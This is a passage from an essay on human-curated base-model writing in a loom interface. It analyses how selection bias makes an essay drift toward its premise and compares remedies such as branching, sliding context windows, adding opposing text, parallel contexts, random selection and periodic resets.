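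These tasks have correct answers, and the user's messages contain everything needed to find them. But the model writes nearly all of an essay in a loom, so deleting the model's text would delete the essay. It is also unclear who would write a reliable summary. In another of Şenol's tests, which ran for 100 turns, accuracy with the full history fell from about 60 to 10 percent within twenty turns, while an up-to-date summary kept it more than 50 points higher. But a program wrote that summary by computing the correct state of the task, which is impossible for an essay about whether forests remember.

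In the same test, logical coherence scores fell far less than accuracy, so the models' reasoning still looked orderly when their answers were mostly wrong. This is a reason for curators not to rely on how the text reads.

Compression can also preserve the part of a session that a reset is meant to remove. *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026) reports that assistants did as well with the most relevant 5 percent of a user's history as with all of it, and about equally well with a summary of the same size. In a session of 40 endorsing passages, 5 percent is two, which leaves the believer at 64 percent. A search for the passages most relevant to the memory of forests would also tend to find those that state the premise most directly.

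### Branching from an earlier point

Branching from an earlier passage in Loom returns the model's predictions to what they were at that point. The later pages remain in the tree, so this kind of reset loses the least work.

Branching only helps if it goes back to before the drift. In a session of thirty endorsing passages, going back to the twentieth leaves the believer above 98 percent, even with α = 0.5. Going back to the second leaves it at 64 percent under ideal updating and 44 percent with α = 0.5. Curators usually branch every paragraph or so, which removes little text. Even when they return to an early passage, they remember what they liked about the old branch and may pick new candidates that resemble it.

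According to *The Compleat Cybornaut*, small changes to the context are more likely to send a base model's text in a very different direction, while chat models tend to return to the same kind of output. A new branch from near the start of the session could therefore develop quite differently, if the curator lets it.

### Changing the settings but keeping the text

When a branch has become dull, *The Compleat Cybornaut* suggests raising the temperature or generating more candidates. With the believer at 97 percent, a batch of four has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one passage that doesn't endorse the premise, and a batch of ten has a 92 percent chance. A larger batch therefore gives the curator more chances to abandon the premise, but also more passages to choose the most appealing endorsement from.

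Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found that changing the prompt, model or temperature did little to interrupt a different kind of loop. They had chat models paraphrase a text 15 times, each time starting from the latest version. The models soon began to alternate between two similar wordings, so each version resembled the one two steps before it. The cycle persisted when the researchers switched randomly among four prompts and when they alternated among four models. Higher temperatures produced more variation and weakened the cycle but did not stop it.

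Paraphrasing is a special case because the text is supposed to keep its meaning and each version can easily be turned back into the last. Open-ended writing can break from an earlier pattern in more ways. Still, a curator who switches to another base model mid-session gives it the same twenty passages that seem to be written by a believer. The new model may have different priors, but it has the same evidence about who is writing.

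### A sliding context window

A curator could also limit the context to the last few passages. Old endorsements then drop out as new ones arrive, so the evidence for the believer can't keep accumulating. The following figures assume that the curator chooses from four candidates and keeps an endorsing one whenever possible, and that the believer's probability is again 10 percent when the window is empty.

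| Text in the context | Candidates that endorse, in the long run | Kept passages that endorse |
|---|---|---|
| Last passage only | 35% | 81% |
| Last two passages | 55% | 94% |
| Whole session | 80% | Over 99% |

With only one passage in the window, the share rises only from 26 to 35 percent before the drift stops. With two passages, more than half of the full drift occurs. In every case, most of the finished text still endorses the premise because the curator selects for it.

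The context window would have to be very short to reduce the drift, and the essay would then become less coherent. It might repeat a point from the previous page or switch to a different species by mistake. A very short window may also replace drift toward the curator's framing with drift toward the model's own tendencies, as in the telephone-game chains of Perez and colleagues.

### Adding opposing text

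In the first table, two non-endorsing passages cancelled two of the four endorsing ones. This cancellation assumes that the model treats both kinds of passage as the same author's views. If the curator pastes in a botanist's objections, the model may treat them as quotations, since people who argue for a cause often quote their critics to answer them.

Suppose a believer includes a quoted objection in 15 percent of passages and a sceptic does so in 30 percent. Each objection then only halves the odds that the writer is a believer, and two of them reduce the probability from 97 to 88 percent. But essays usually follow an objection with a reply. If the curator keeps a reply endorsing the premise after each objection, each reply multiplies the odds by 4, and the probability rises to 99 percent.

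The objections slow the drift, but the essay now reads as if its writer had considered the other side and rejected it. The curator may find the thesis more convincing because it has survived criticism, even though the curator chose how that criticism was answered. The model might offer weak replies, strong replies and outright concessions, and the curator needs to keep only one of them.

Opposing text should have more effect if it changes what the essay's own author would say next. For example, the author could report measurements showing that damaged roots caused the early loss of leaves, and then withdraw the claim about memory. The author would then need to explain any return to confident endorsement. This is harder than adding a critic, probably because the curator would have to discard some pages that depend on the withdrawn claim.

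Shnaidman's results suggest that the content of a correction matters. The user's admission of error alone seldom helped, but when Shnaidman kept the whole conversation and added trusted evidence for the right answer, accuracy rose from 37 to 93 percent. The evidence came from the benchmarks' own reference material, so it amounted to an answer key. A curator with a speculative thesis has no answer key, but could add field data or published studies, much as developers mix real data into retraining loops to keep a model near its original distribution.

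### Changing the implied author or genre

The same four passages provide different evidence in a different kind of document. A curator could quote them below the sentence "The book under review makes the following claims." The passages would then be evidence of what the book's author believes, while the next sentence would be the reviewer's. If believing and sceptical reviewers were equally likely to quote these passages, the quotations would not change the odds that the reviewer is a believer.

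Janus has used base models in similar ways, to write comment sections for drafts and to continue dialogues in which simulated researchers criticise an idea. This can produce objections that would not appear in an essay written in one voice. It loses less than a reset because the curator keeps all of the text, but it produces a review or a discussion instead of the next page of the essay. If the curator returns to the essay without changing it, the model is again continuing a text that reads as the work of someone who believes its argument.

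The new frame also doesn't remove the old vocabulary. A reviewer who has quoted "memory" twenty times may keep using the word, since repetition can raise a word's probability without any inference about the author. The choice of genre can also determine the outcome in advance. For example, comments on a website for admirers of talking trees will probably praise the essay.

### Parallel contexts from opposed premises

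A curator could use separate contexts for two essays, one arguing that forests remember and the other that they don't. The model then can't quote either essay as an opposing view in the other. If the curator selects text that supports each essay's assigned premise, both essays will drift toward their premises, and each may become fluent and confident.

Generating essays from opposite premises makes the drift visible but doesn't interrupt it. When two essays confidently reach opposite conclusions, it is harder to regard either as the model's considered opinion. If something useful appears in both, such as the same study of root damage, it isn't there merely because one premise favoured it, though the curator would still have to check that the study exists.

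The method requires generating and reading twice as much text, and it depends on the curator selecting with equal care for both sides. A curator who believes that forests have memory might unknowingly keep dull or clumsy passages for the sceptic. Asking someone with the opposite view to curate the second context would reduce this problem.

### Keeping some continuations at random

Random choices interrupt the curator's selection. If the believer's probability starts at 10 percent, a deliberate choice among four candidates raises it to 22 percent on average, while a random choice leaves the average at 10. A curator who flips a coin at each step to decide whether to choose deliberately or keep a random candidate would raise the average to 16 percent.

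Random keeping can prevent some of the drift early in a session, but it can't undo drift that has already happened. With the believer at 10 percent, about 45 percent of the choices would have to be random for the log-odds to stop rising on average. At even odds, a random choice doesn't move the log-odds on average, so any deliberate choices still push them toward the believer. At 97 percent, 78 percent of the candidates endorse the premise, so a random choice will usually endorse it too.

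Picking candidates at random makes the prose worse, because some will be off the subject, contradict an earlier page or end in nonsense. A curator could discard only the broken candidates and pick at random from the rest, which would keep the text readable. But deciding which candidates are broken also takes judgment, and a curator committed to the premise may be quicker to find fault with a passage that denies it.

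### What happens after the reset

A reset changes what the model receives but not the curator's selection rule, so the drift can begin again. If the drift took four passages the first time, it will probably take about four the next time.

Regular resets can limit the drift. If every kept passage endorses the premise and the curator resets after every fourth one, candidates endorse the premise 26, 38, 58 and 73 percent of the time over each cycle, an average of 49 percent. Resetting after every second passage lowers the average to 32 percent, compared with nearly 80 percent in a long session without resets. These averages only hold if the curator carries no endorsing passages into the new context. Carrying over two would start each new cycle at 58 percent.

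The second session may even drift faster than the first if the curator has come to like the premise. The model would start from the same probabilities, but the curator would now select for the premise starting with the first batch. If someone else took over the clean context, the selection rule would change too, but the text might then drift toward the new curator's framing.
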